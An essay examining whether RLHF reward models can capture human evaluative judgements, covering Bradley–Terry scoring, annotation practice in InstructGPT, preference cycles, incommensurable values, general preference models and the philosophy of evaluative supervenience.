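# Whether reward models can capture human evaluative judgements of AI outputs

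## What does a reward model learn from, and what would count as capturing a judgement?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, most often a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of which of two responses a person judged better, then use it to score responses that nobody has judged. They use those scores to train the language model, in a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on human comparisons because most people can pick the more helpful of two answers or the funnier of two poems, even though nobody can write a formula for either quality.

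Whether such a network can capture the judgements it learns from is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one. The judgements may depend on facts about a response that follow no simple pattern, and on circumstances left out of the network's input. How serious either possibility is depends on what the input includes and what "capture" means.

### One comparison from start to finish

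Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's. Training uses only the text of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

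*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human rankings for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so some 33,000 training prompts produced a far larger number of comparisons. Written instructions told the annotators to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained how to trade these off. Because the annotators had not written the prompts, they also had to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may have guessed wrong.

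The team built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, replacing the layer that produces words with one that outputs a single number. They trained it on the comparisons, then used it instead of annotators in the last stage, which involved about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

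### What reaches the network

A typical reward model receives the text of a prompt and one response. Its input does not include who compared the responses, when they did so, what instructions they had, why they preferred one, or how much they knew about South African politics.

InstructGPT shows that these omissions can matter. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Given the same two responses to a risky request, an annotator could properly choose one under the first rule and the other under the second, and nothing in the reward model's input would indicate which rule applied. Sometimes the annotators lacked context too. The team at one stage asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about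 how people would use the output.

The label also records less than the annotator's full judgement. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes annotation screens on which people mark how much better one response is than the other. An early one at Anthropic had an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". He says almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers may then discard pairs on which annotators disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, describes a pipeline that has three annotators judge each pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so the reward model trains only on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

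Not every label comes from a considered judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists evaluation datasets whose labels come from one person's choice, a majority vote or, in one case, the number of upvotes a social media reply received. Some training pairs involve no human comparison. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) takes part of its training data from a collection of programs in which the "preferred" version is correct and the "rejected" version contains a deliberately introduced bug.

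Generative reward models receive more than the usual input. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as language models that receive judging instructions along with the prompt and two responses, and write out a verdict. Their input includes the judging criteria, but it includes the annotator's knowledge, purposes and circumstances only if somebody writes them into the instructions.

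### The formula that turns choices into scores

Annotators record choices, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things on the evidence of paired comparisons. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. If the reward model gives GPT-4's answer a score of 1.2 and Flan-T5-XXL's answer a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers GPT-4's answer.

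Training compares that probability with what the annotator did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Here the annotator chose GPT-4's answer, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Had the annotator chosen "Jacob Zuma", the model would have given that choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. Since all scores come from the same parameters, training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses, including ones that no annotator has read. This is how the network learns to score new text. Liu and colleagues point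 out that if the underlying language model is held fixed and only the last layer is trained, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of numbers, one for each response.

The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 0.69. InstructGPT's developers therefore had to set a zero point by hand, and chose the average score of the annotators' own demonstration answers. If 69 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 0.8; if 95 do, it is about 2.9. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose A, which may differ from how much better A is. For example, a response that improves on another only by correcting one glaring typo might win nearly every vote and so get a much higher score.

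The formula assumes that a single number per response can account for all the choices, which limits the patterns of choice it can represent. As Liu and colleagues note, it also assumes that every annotator chooses according to the same underlying scores. Dropping the separate reward model does not necessarily remove these assumptions. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model straight from the comparisons, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists other methods without a separate reward model that replace it.

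### What the annotator's choice expresses

So far "preference" and "judgement" have meant much the same thing, but the South African example shows how they can differ.

The record shows only which of two responses a person preferred. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people interpret "preference" in at least three ways, as a disposition to choose one option, as liking it more, or as a judgement that it is better all things considered. The data look the same on every interpretation, so someone who chose GPT-4's answer for its polite tone leaves the same record as someone who chose it after checking the name.

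Someone who makes an evaluative judgement, such as "GPT-4's answer is more helpful", ascribes an evaluative property to the answer, in this case helpfulness, and can be mistaken. As we ordinarily talk, the answer was helpful or unhelpful to the person asking, regardless of what an annotator later thought of it. Non-evaluative features can be stated without praising or blaming anything. For example, the answer "Jacob Zuma" is two words long, while GPT-4's answer is 33 words long, contains a caveat, and names the man who had succeeded Zuma in 2018. The date of the question is also a non-evaluative feature, and it matters because "Jacob Zuma" would have been correct in 2016.

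These features clearly affect how helpful an answer is, but it is less clear how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that one cannot treat an evaluative concept as just another observable feature of a text. To judge whether an action is helpful, they say, a person has to estimate what the recipient is trying to achieve and then work out whether the action furthers it. For example, the caveat in GPT-4's answer helps someone writing a news story but is clutter to someone doing a crossword.

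Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the "stated preferences" of a specific group of people, mostly their annotators and researchers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree. They think the annotators are judging how good a response is as an assistant's answer, for example how well it follows its instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves as users. On this view, the annotators' choices are evidence about standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The written instructions for annotators mostly support this view, since they define the standards at length. But in borderline cases annotators are told to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task, which sounds much more like a request for a preference. An InstructGPT label is therefore probably a judgement when the case is clear and closer to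 a personal preference when it is borderline, and the data do not record which kind each label is.

### Fit, predict, track

A reward model could capture human judgements in three senses. It *fits* if it reproduces the choices in its training data. It *predicts* if it correctly forecasts choices that people have not yet made. It *tracks* if its scores follow the quality being judged, so that if people are judging helpfulness, for example, the more helpful response gets the higher score.

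A reward model can fit annotators' past choices without predicting new ones, and it can predict new ones without tracking correctness. Suppose a developer collects comparisons of answers about heads of government from annotators who all stopped following the news early in 2017. Shown the two South African answers, they choose "Jacob Zuma". A large enough network can memorise every pair they judged and still do no better than chance on the next question. Another network learns that they favour whoever held office in early 2017. It predicts their choices very well, including their preference for "Angela Merkel" over any later German chancellor, but it gives the higher score to the wrong answer wherever the office has since changed hands. A third network that favoured the true answers would track correctness better than either, but it would score worst of the three on any test that used these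 annotators' choices as the standard.

A reward model can fit its training comparisons but predict new ones poorly. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in this way after a single pass. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. The team fixed the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, and accuracy on comparisons outside the training data improved a great deal.

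How well a reward model predicts human judgements depends on whose judgements they are. In another experiment, the same team split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators whose comparisons were used in training 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is decent evidence that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked for the same project, so the result is only weak evidence that the models would predict the judgements of people in general.

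Neither figure directly measures tracking, since both treat the annotators' choices as correct. A reward model can predict labels more accurately by learning the annotators' quirks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the rule of thumb that validation accuracy of 68 to 75% is good, and that anything higher often means the model has learned artefacts of the annotation. Lambert calls accuracy on benchmarks of preference pairs "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the reward model to classify comparisons but need it to improve a language model, and accurate classification does not guarantee that improvement.

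Whether it is enough for a reward model to predict annotators' choices depends on what one wants the model for. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation, which they contrast with an accurate representation of human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for more. If annotators' choices are evidence about standards of good assistance, a model that reproduces the annotators' mistakes about those standards has failed, however well it predicts their choices. Someone who thinks an answer is helpful if people judge it helpful will see less difference between predicting choices and capturing standards, but would still have to say which people, and how well informed they must be.

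## Can every set of comparisons be turned into a single score?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can fit a set of comparisons only if some assignment of scores puts every winner above its loser. For a finite set of comparisons without ties, such an assignment exists whenever there is no cycle, meaning a chain in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on until some response beats A. Each response that beats nothing can score 0, and each other response can score one more than the highest score among those it beats. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant then pushes the Bradley–Terry probability of every recorded choice towards 1 and the training loss towards 0.

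The way most preference data is collected almost guarantees that a single score will fit it. If each prompt comes with two responses and each response appears in only one pair, no cycle can form, so a perfect scoring exists even if the labels are random. Collecting rankings, as InstructGPT's developers did, doesn't produce cycles either, because pairs from the same ranking can't conflict with each other. So when a reward model fits its training labels perfectly, we learn that the network is large enough, but almost nothing about whether a single score can represent people's judgements.

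### The odds have to multiply

Probabilities of choice are harder to fit than single choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a person prefers A to B are e^(a − b). Since a − c is the sum of a − b and b − c, it follows that

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If A beats B with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. If B also beats C with probability 0.7, the Bradley–Terry model requires the odds for A over C to be 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, which is a probability of 0.845. Ranking A above B above C only requires that probability to be above 0.5. If people actually choose A over C 70% of the time, or 95%, their majority preferences still form a consistent ranking, but no Bradley–Terry scores will reproduce all three percentages.

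### Three responses in a circle

Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Score differences around a loop always sum to zero, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. But the log-odds of each preference are ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, so the three sum to 2.54. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make the same argument for a loop in which each probability is two-thirds, and prove that the further this sum is from zero, the higher the minimum loss of a single-score model.

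The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the prediction for C against A by at least as much. With equal scores, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693. A predictor that gave the preferred response in each pair a probability of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.611. It would also pick the winner 70% of the time. The best strict ranking of the three responses gets one pair backwards and picks the winner 57% of the time on average.

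The equal scores are also misleading. Someone reading them would conclude that people find the three responses equally good and split evenly on each pair, when in fact people have a clear preference in every pair.

A more capable network can't solve this. Dong and colleagues show why by dividing a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. "Embedding loss" arises when the network's internal representation treats two different responses as the same, so that they must get the same score. "Agreement cost" is the loss that remains because no single scoring matches the preferences, even among responses the network can tell apart. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, embedding loss fell as the representation became finer, while agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. I would not read much into that last finding. Any score computable from a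 coarse representation is also computable from a finer one that preserves its distinctions, so the best achievable total can't get worse. The rise in the total beyond the intermediate size presumably reflects how the team fitted the scores.

### Where circles come from

A circle needs no irrational judges. Take three explanations of why the sky is blue, with different strengths:

| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Detail |
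|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose three people compare A, B and C, each judging by a different column. Each person has a consistent ranking. But A beats B by two votes to one (on rigour and vividness), B beats C by two to one (rigour and detail), and C beats A by two to one (vividness and detail). This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century.

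When each pair gets only one label, two people are enough to create a circle of preferences, even if neither contradicts themselves. This happens if the person who cares about rigour labels A against B and the person who cares about detail labels the other two pairs.

A single person can produce the same circle by choosing whichever response wins on more qualities. Raheja and Pochhi similarly attribute cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Small differences can also cause a circle. Suppose answer X has one error and 300 words, Y has two errors and 200 words, and Z has three errors and 100 words. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error will choose the shorter answer in the close pairs, Y over X and Z over Y. But she will notice the two-error difference between X and Z, and choose X. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on cleaning the training data of AI evaluators,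 identifies both patterns in language models that judge text: differences too small to notice, and responses that excel at different things.

Consistent people can together produce a circle of only limited strength. A ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the circle's three comparisons, so in any mixture of rankings, average agreement with the circle is at most two-thirds per pair. The circle with 0.7 on every pair exceeds this limit, so if each person gives fixed verdicts, at least one in ten must personally be judging in a circle. Random error of the Bradley–Terry kind doesn't raise the limit, because it amounts to a person's ranking varying from one occasion to the next.

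Several teams have measured how often AI judges (language models that compare outputs) produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples of answers in which two of the verdicts already rule out a cycle. In the remaining triples, a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle half the time, so all three judges are far more consistent than chance. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama-3 model on other collections of responses.

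These rates are for machines and may not carry over to people. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but their largest source consists of preferences inferred from the vote totals of comments on sites such as Reddit, and totals, like rankings, can't form a circle. The joke ratings and sushi rankings that Dong and colleagues used can't form a circle within one person either, but when pooled across people they still didn't fit a single score exactly. That is decent evidence that the problem exists in human preferences, though part of the misfit may come from odds that fail to multiply, which can happen without a circle.

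### Values that share no scale

The problems so far arise because people have too many preferences to fit on one scale. Some philosophers think people may also have too few, because some pairs of good things cannot be measured on a common scale.

Someone who has just lost a job might get two replies, one warm and the other full of practical advice. A careful judge may think that neither is better, but this doesn't mean that they are equally good. If they were, any improvement to the warm reply, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, would make it better than the practical one. The judge may well think that the fixed reply is better than the original but still not better than the practical one, in which case the two original replies were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

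Many who accept it conclude that the two replies are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such things are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Part of her case is that a superb example of one kind is clearly better than a dreadful example of another, as the warm reply is better than a dreadful practical one. If the dreadful reply is improved in small steps until it matches the good practical one, it is hard to believe that any single step makes it incomparable with the warm reply. Critics respond that "better" may be vague here, or that one reply is better and the judge can't tell which.

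Scores can't represent parity, because if two scores are equal, any increase in one puts it ahead. Suppose that people prefer the mended warm reply to the original 95% of the time, but split evenly when they compare either of them with the practical reply. These preferences aren't circular, but they don't fit Bradley–Terry, under which an even split between the original and the practical reply means that the mended one must beat the practical one 95% of the time. If annotators judge the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that the mended reply beats the original only 79% of the time. They also predict that the mended reply beats the practical one 66% of the time, and that the practical one beats the original 66% of the time, although people split evenly on both pairs.

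This pattern could arise even if the replies are not on a par. Half the annotators might strongly prefer warmth and the other half advice, with the repair changing nobody's mind. Or there might be a single scale of quality, but people easily spot small differences between near-copies and struggle to compare very different replies. Bradley–Terry fails in all three cases because it turns the same gap in scores into the same probability, however similar the two responses are. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence against a single scale than it might seem.

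Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object both to the single scale and to preferences themselves. They point out that utility functions (numerical scores for how much someone values each outcome) assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. People may not have complete preferences when they can't or won't trade one value off against another. Annotation can hide this problem, because an annotator who must choose between a warm reply and a practical one will pick one, and the label will look the same as one that records a clear preference.

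Their other objection would apply even if every preference fitted on a scale. They think that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that recording only the preference loses the content of those values. Much of that content lies in what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "tactful" or "patronising", which describe and evaluate at once. Suppose one annotator chooses the warm reply because it is kind and another chooses it because it is short. Their labels are identical, but they will disagree when choosing between a long, kind reply and a short, curt one. A network may well represent both kindness and length, but those labels give no basis for relying on one over the other.

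I think this is the more serious objection for predicting new judgements, since it remains even when nobody's preferences are cyclic or incomplete. More varied comparisons would reduce the problem, because in some pairs the kinder response would not be the briefer one. But whoever collects those pairs needs some idea of which reasons to separate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. InstructGPT is an awkward case because its developers used written instructions to do some of this scaling for the annotators. Some of the consistency in such data therefore comes from the developer's policy, which the annotators may not share.

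### Noise, several scores and partial orders

The simplest defence of the single score is that cycles are mostly noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models and their training data, takes roughly this view in practice. It acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive but uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. Its data pipeline corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reference reward model.

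How much this loses depends on where the cycles come from. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators. The policy seems fine for near ties, since it matters little which response wins. But when two groups want different things, "correcting" the labels means overruling one of them. The policy also makes the cleaned data useless for testing whether judgements fit a single score, because a model that assigns scores helped decide which judgements to keep.

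Another reply is to use several scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies the choices a language model makes when researchers repeatedly ask it to compare items. These choices can look incoherent when pooled, but a method that assumes several underlying orderings can separate them. In the paper's illustration, the method recovers two consistent orderings from answers that form a cycle. The same mathematics applies to a pool of annotators, and the method would work well for the three people who each cared about one column of the table. If the cycles come from one person who counts up the qualities in each pair, there are no separate consistent judges to recover, though one could still score each quality separately.

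Several scores can predict more comparisons than one score can, but training a language model usually requires a single judgement of each response. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that reward systems with multiple dimensions generally add them up to reach a final decision. The sum is a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which again raises the question of how to weigh warmth against advice.

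A partial order avoids the weights by leaving some pairs unranked. For example, one reply might count as better than another only if it is at least as good on both warmth and advice and strictly better on one. If the warm reply scores 5 for warmth and 2 for advice, and the practical reply scores 2 and 5, neither is better. A small improvement to the warm reply might raise its scores to 5.1 and 2, which puts it above the original but leaves it unranked against the practical reply. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, including utilities that are vectors or intervals. However, a partial order gives no guidance on the unranked pairs, and it still cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Developers would also need to let annotators answer "neither" and to distinguish that answer from a tie.

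### Predicting each pair directly

A more radical option is to predict the outcome of each comparison without scoring individual responses. Early models of this type processed both responses together. They can represent any pattern of preference, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so a hundred responses make 4,950 pairs.

General preference models reduce this cost by giving each response a list of numbers and combining two lists with a fixed formula. In the two-number version, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as its building block, response *i* has the numbers (x_i, y_i), and the score for *i* against *j* is

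s(i, j) = x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j

The logistic function then converts s into a probability, just as it converts score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

This formula can represent the cycle of preferences that a single score could not. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the score of A against B is the sine of 120 degrees, or 0.866. The scores of B against C and C against A are the same. Each corresponds to a probability of 0.704, and a slightly smaller radius would make it exactly 0.7.

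Two numbers per response are not always enough. For example, they can't represent a fourth response that beats all three, because a response on this diagram beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points never fit inside half a turn. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed list length, there is some cycle for which the model can't also represent a response that beats every member. They propose a hybrid that adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the cyclic part.

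The measured benefit of allowing cycles is small. Huang and colleagues trained each type of model on the same preference data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, two general preference models scored 70.08% and 69.69%, and the better hybrid scored 70.95%. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the best hybrid beat Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points. I would treat the gain on Llama with caution. Removing one component from the other hybrid raised its score by 0.58 points, so differences of this size may be partly luck. The benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring the benefit, because a cycle has no best response. On artificial data with cycles built in, the hybrid learned the cycles faster and more accurately than the general preference model.

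Training a language model on such predictions also needs a new goal, because no response has the highest score. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual substitute, Nash learning, which looks for a policy (a way of choosing responses) that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 0.7 circle, a language model that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A model that gives A, B and C a third of the time each wins half the time against any model that chooses among the three.

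A model that doesn't assume a single score for each response needs more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two estimators for K responses to one prompt, with the same number of human labels for each pair. The first treats every pair separately and uses the share of annotators who chose each response. The second assumes that each response has a score and estimates it from all K − 1 pairs in which the response appears. Because the second estimator pools more labels, the guaranteed limit on its worst error is lower by a factor of roughly the square root of K. Under the paper's formulas, at 95% confidence, the pair-by-pair limit is 1.8 times higher for nine responses and about six times higher for a hundred. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the pair-by-pair estimator would need about three times as many labels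 to match the score-based guarantee for nine responses, and 37 times as many for a hundred.

Larger errors matter more once a language model trains against the predictions, because training pushes the model towards responses that the evaluator overrates. Formenti and colleagues conclude that general preference models can be more prone to this kind of over-optimisation than reward models. Their argument is heuristic, as they acknowledge, because it compares upper limits on error rather than actual errors and assumes that the true preferences fit a score, which is the case most favourable to reward models. The pair-by-pair estimator also treats each pair separately, whereas a real general preference model uses the same network for all pairs. Their main experiments use only general preference models, so they don't test whether reward models would do better. *General Preference Reinforcement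 Learning* addresses this risk with a monitor that changes the weight on each dimension when training starts to drift.

When annotators nearly agree on a scale, pooling their labels through a single score probably helps a developer more than being able to represent a few weak cycles. This advantage disappears when a cycle is strong. In the 0.7 circle, the pair-by-pair estimate approaches 0.7 as the developer collects more labels, while the Bradley–Terry prediction stays at 0.5.

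## Must two things alike in every other respect be equally good?

A single-score reward model and a general preference model can represent different patterns of preference, but a trained network of either kind always gives the same output for the same input. It can therefore track helpfulness perfectly only if helpfulness never differs between two cases with the same input. Philosophers have long defended, and most accept, a similar claim about value in general, that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. This claim, called supervenience, implies that some function takes complete descriptions of things to verdicts about how good they are. How much this helps someone training a network depends on what the function is like.

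### Moore's duplicates and Hare's pictures

G. E. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, thought that people who insist goodness or beauty is not "subjective" are defending something more than objectivity. If "better" meant "better fitted to survive", it would be an objective matter which of two types of human being was better, but the answer would depend on circumstances, and the better type here might be the worse one under other laws of nature. Moore expected opponents of subjectivism to dislike this theory just as much. He concluded that they want value to be intrinsic, which means that it depends solely on a thing's own nature. A thing therefore can't have such value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another, and anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree.

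Helpfulness is not intrinsic in this sense, since "Jacob Zuma" was a helpful answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" in 2016 and isn't now. But a version of Moore's claim about duplicates still holds if the comparison includes the circumstances. Two identical answers, given to exactly similar people in exactly similar situations, must surely be equally helpful.

R. M. Hare brought the word "supervenience" into the discussion in 1952, with an example that Franzén quotes in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*. Two pictures by the same artist hang side by side, and one is a replica of the other. We can say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. A listener would ask what makes the difference, and if we answered "nothing", would suspect that we were misusing "good". Hare allowed that we may be unable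 to say what the difference is, but he insisted that there must be one.

A signed picture also differs from an unsigned one in some further way, because it has extra paint on it. Franzén replies to this objection that the meaning of "signed" already connects it to facts of that kind, whereas no description of paint and canvas amounts, by its meaning alone, to calling a picture good. If only one of two pictures is good, we know they must differ in some other way, but not what sort of difference to look for. Franzén adds that it is just as odd to call only one of two identical cocktails tasty, or only one of two identical stand-up routines funny. Supervenience therefore covers taste and humour as well as morality, which is useful here because annotators judge all three.

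### Weak and strong, individual and global, narrow and broad

Later philosophers, above all Jaegwon Kim, distinguished several versions of the claim. The standard formula for the strong one comes from Kim's work:

□ ∀F∈E ∀x [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx ∧ □ ∀y (Gy → Fy))]

E is the family of evaluative properties, B is the family of base properties, and the box means "necessarily". The formula means that, necessarily, anything with an evaluative property F also has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. G can be a very long conjunction that covers every non-evaluative fact about a response, its reader and the occasion.

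Weak supervenience is the same formula without the second box. Duplicates must match in value within any one possible world (a complete way things could have been), but the link between base and value can vary from world to world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* explains, weak supervenience allows one world in which the right acts are those that maximise happiness and another in which they are those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, a combination that strong supervenience rules out.

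James Dreier has an argument for strong supervenience, which Franzén endorses. Hare noticed that nobody could be just like St Francis in every descriptive respect without also being a good man. It seems equally clear that St Francis himself could not have been the same in every descriptive respect and failed to be good. Weak supervenience doesn't cover this second claim, because it doesn't apply to comparisons between the actual Francis and Francis as he might have been.

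Hare and his successor Simon Blackburn nevertheless accepted only the weak version. Franzén thinks this was mainly because they believed that all necessity comes from the meanings of words. On that assumption, strong supervenience would require some non-evaluative description of Francis to mean, by itself, that he was good, and they denied that any description does. Most philosophers now recognise other kinds of necessity. For example, every gold atom must have 79 protons, although nobody could learn this from the meaning of the word "gold". The concept of goodness can therefore imply that *some* base property guarantees goodness without settling which one.

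Versions of supervenience also differ in what they compare and which facts they include in the base. Individual supervenience compares things or people, and global supervenience compares whole worlds. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a perfect counterfeit dollar bill has exactly the same marks as a genuine one, so being genuine does not supervene on the marks. It supervenes on a wider set of facts that includes who printed the bill and where. Individual supervenience can handle such cases if its base includes a thing's relations to everything else.

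Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, also uses Nicholas Sturgeon's distinction between a narrow version of supervenience, which excludes the supervening properties from the base, and a broad version, which includes them. The broad version can be trivial, because two answers can't differ in helpfulness without differing in helpfulness. Only a narrow version matters to someone training a reward model, since a description that already included "helpful" would give away the answer.

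None of these versions explains why anything is good. A circle's area and the length of its radius each supervene on the other, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, but they can't each explain the other.

### From supervenience to a function

The usual case for strong supervenience starts with particular examples. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, observes that a genocide exactly like Rwanda's in every other respect could not have been wonderful. The same seems true of ordinary things such as promises, and strong supervenience accounts for all these impossibilities at once. Many philosophers also share Henry Sidgwick's view that we may have to accept unexplained variation in the physical world but not in right and wrong.

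Suppose, then, that strong supervenience is true. A function from descriptions to verdicts follows in four steps.

1. For any case x, let D(x) be its complete base description, with everything non-evaluative that is true of x, including its relations to other things.
2. Take two possible cases x and y with D(x) = D(y). If x is good, it has some base property G that guarantees goodness. Since y has every base property that x has, y has G too, and is therefore good. The same reasoning runs from y to x, so the two cases match in every evaluative respect.
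3. Each complete description d therefore goes with exactly one verdict. Let f(d) be the verdict on any case that fits d. No conflict can arise, because all such cases agree.
4. For every possible case x, the verdict on x is f(D(x)).

Conversely, if such a function exists, two cases with the same description can't differ in value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* therefore treats supervenience and determination as the same relation described from opposite directions.

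The same argument applies to comparisons. If "better than" supervenes on the facts about two responses and their circumstances, some function maps each complete description of a pair to a verdict. That function need not come from a single score for each response. Of three explanations of why the sky is blue, the first could be better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. This wouldn't violate supervenience as long as exact copies of them compared in the same way.

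Weak supervenience gives a separate function f for each possible world, but it is sometimes trivially true. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, notes that if the base includes location in space and time, no two things in the same world share a complete description. Weak supervenience then holds however goodness is distributed, because f can be a table with a separate entry for each thing. Reward models can fit random labels for much the same reason when each response appears in only one pair. Strong supervenience rules out more because it also constrains how things could have been, and it is more demanding still if the base contains only properties that two different things could share. If the base included "being this very response", an exact copy of a good response could be bad.

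### What the function might be like

Supervenience allows f to be very complicated. The base property that always accompanies goodness could be an infinitely long list of complete descriptions of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls links of this kind "gruesome". Moral particularists, who deny that principles can capture ethics, can accept supervenience partly because it allows such links. Margaret Little argues that such an over-specific list explains nothing, and Jonathan Dancy argues that a principle should be something people can use.

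Supervenience helps little with learning. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features settle how good a response is. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete descriptions. A developer who obtained the correct verdict on 33,000 of them, about the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, would have covered 3%. Supervenience guarantees that those descriptions will get the same verdicts if they turn up again, but it implies nothing about the verdicts on the other 97%.

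Supervenience is only about cases that are exactly alike, but learning from examples depends on similar cases getting similar verdicts. Two answers about a drug's dose can differ by one decimal point, and one may be helpful and the other lethal. Supervenience therefore doesn't settle whether goodness follows a pattern that can be learned from examples.

Even if a response's complete description determines how good it is, part of that description may not. Suppose that a response is good exactly when it has an even number of the 20 features. This rule is very simple, but if each feature is present half the time, independently of the rest, someone who knows whether 19 of them are present can only guess whether the response is good. Real evaluation is presumably easier to predict, since a few facts about an answer often settle whether it is useful. But that depends on the answers and the people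 who need them, and doesn't follow from supervenience.

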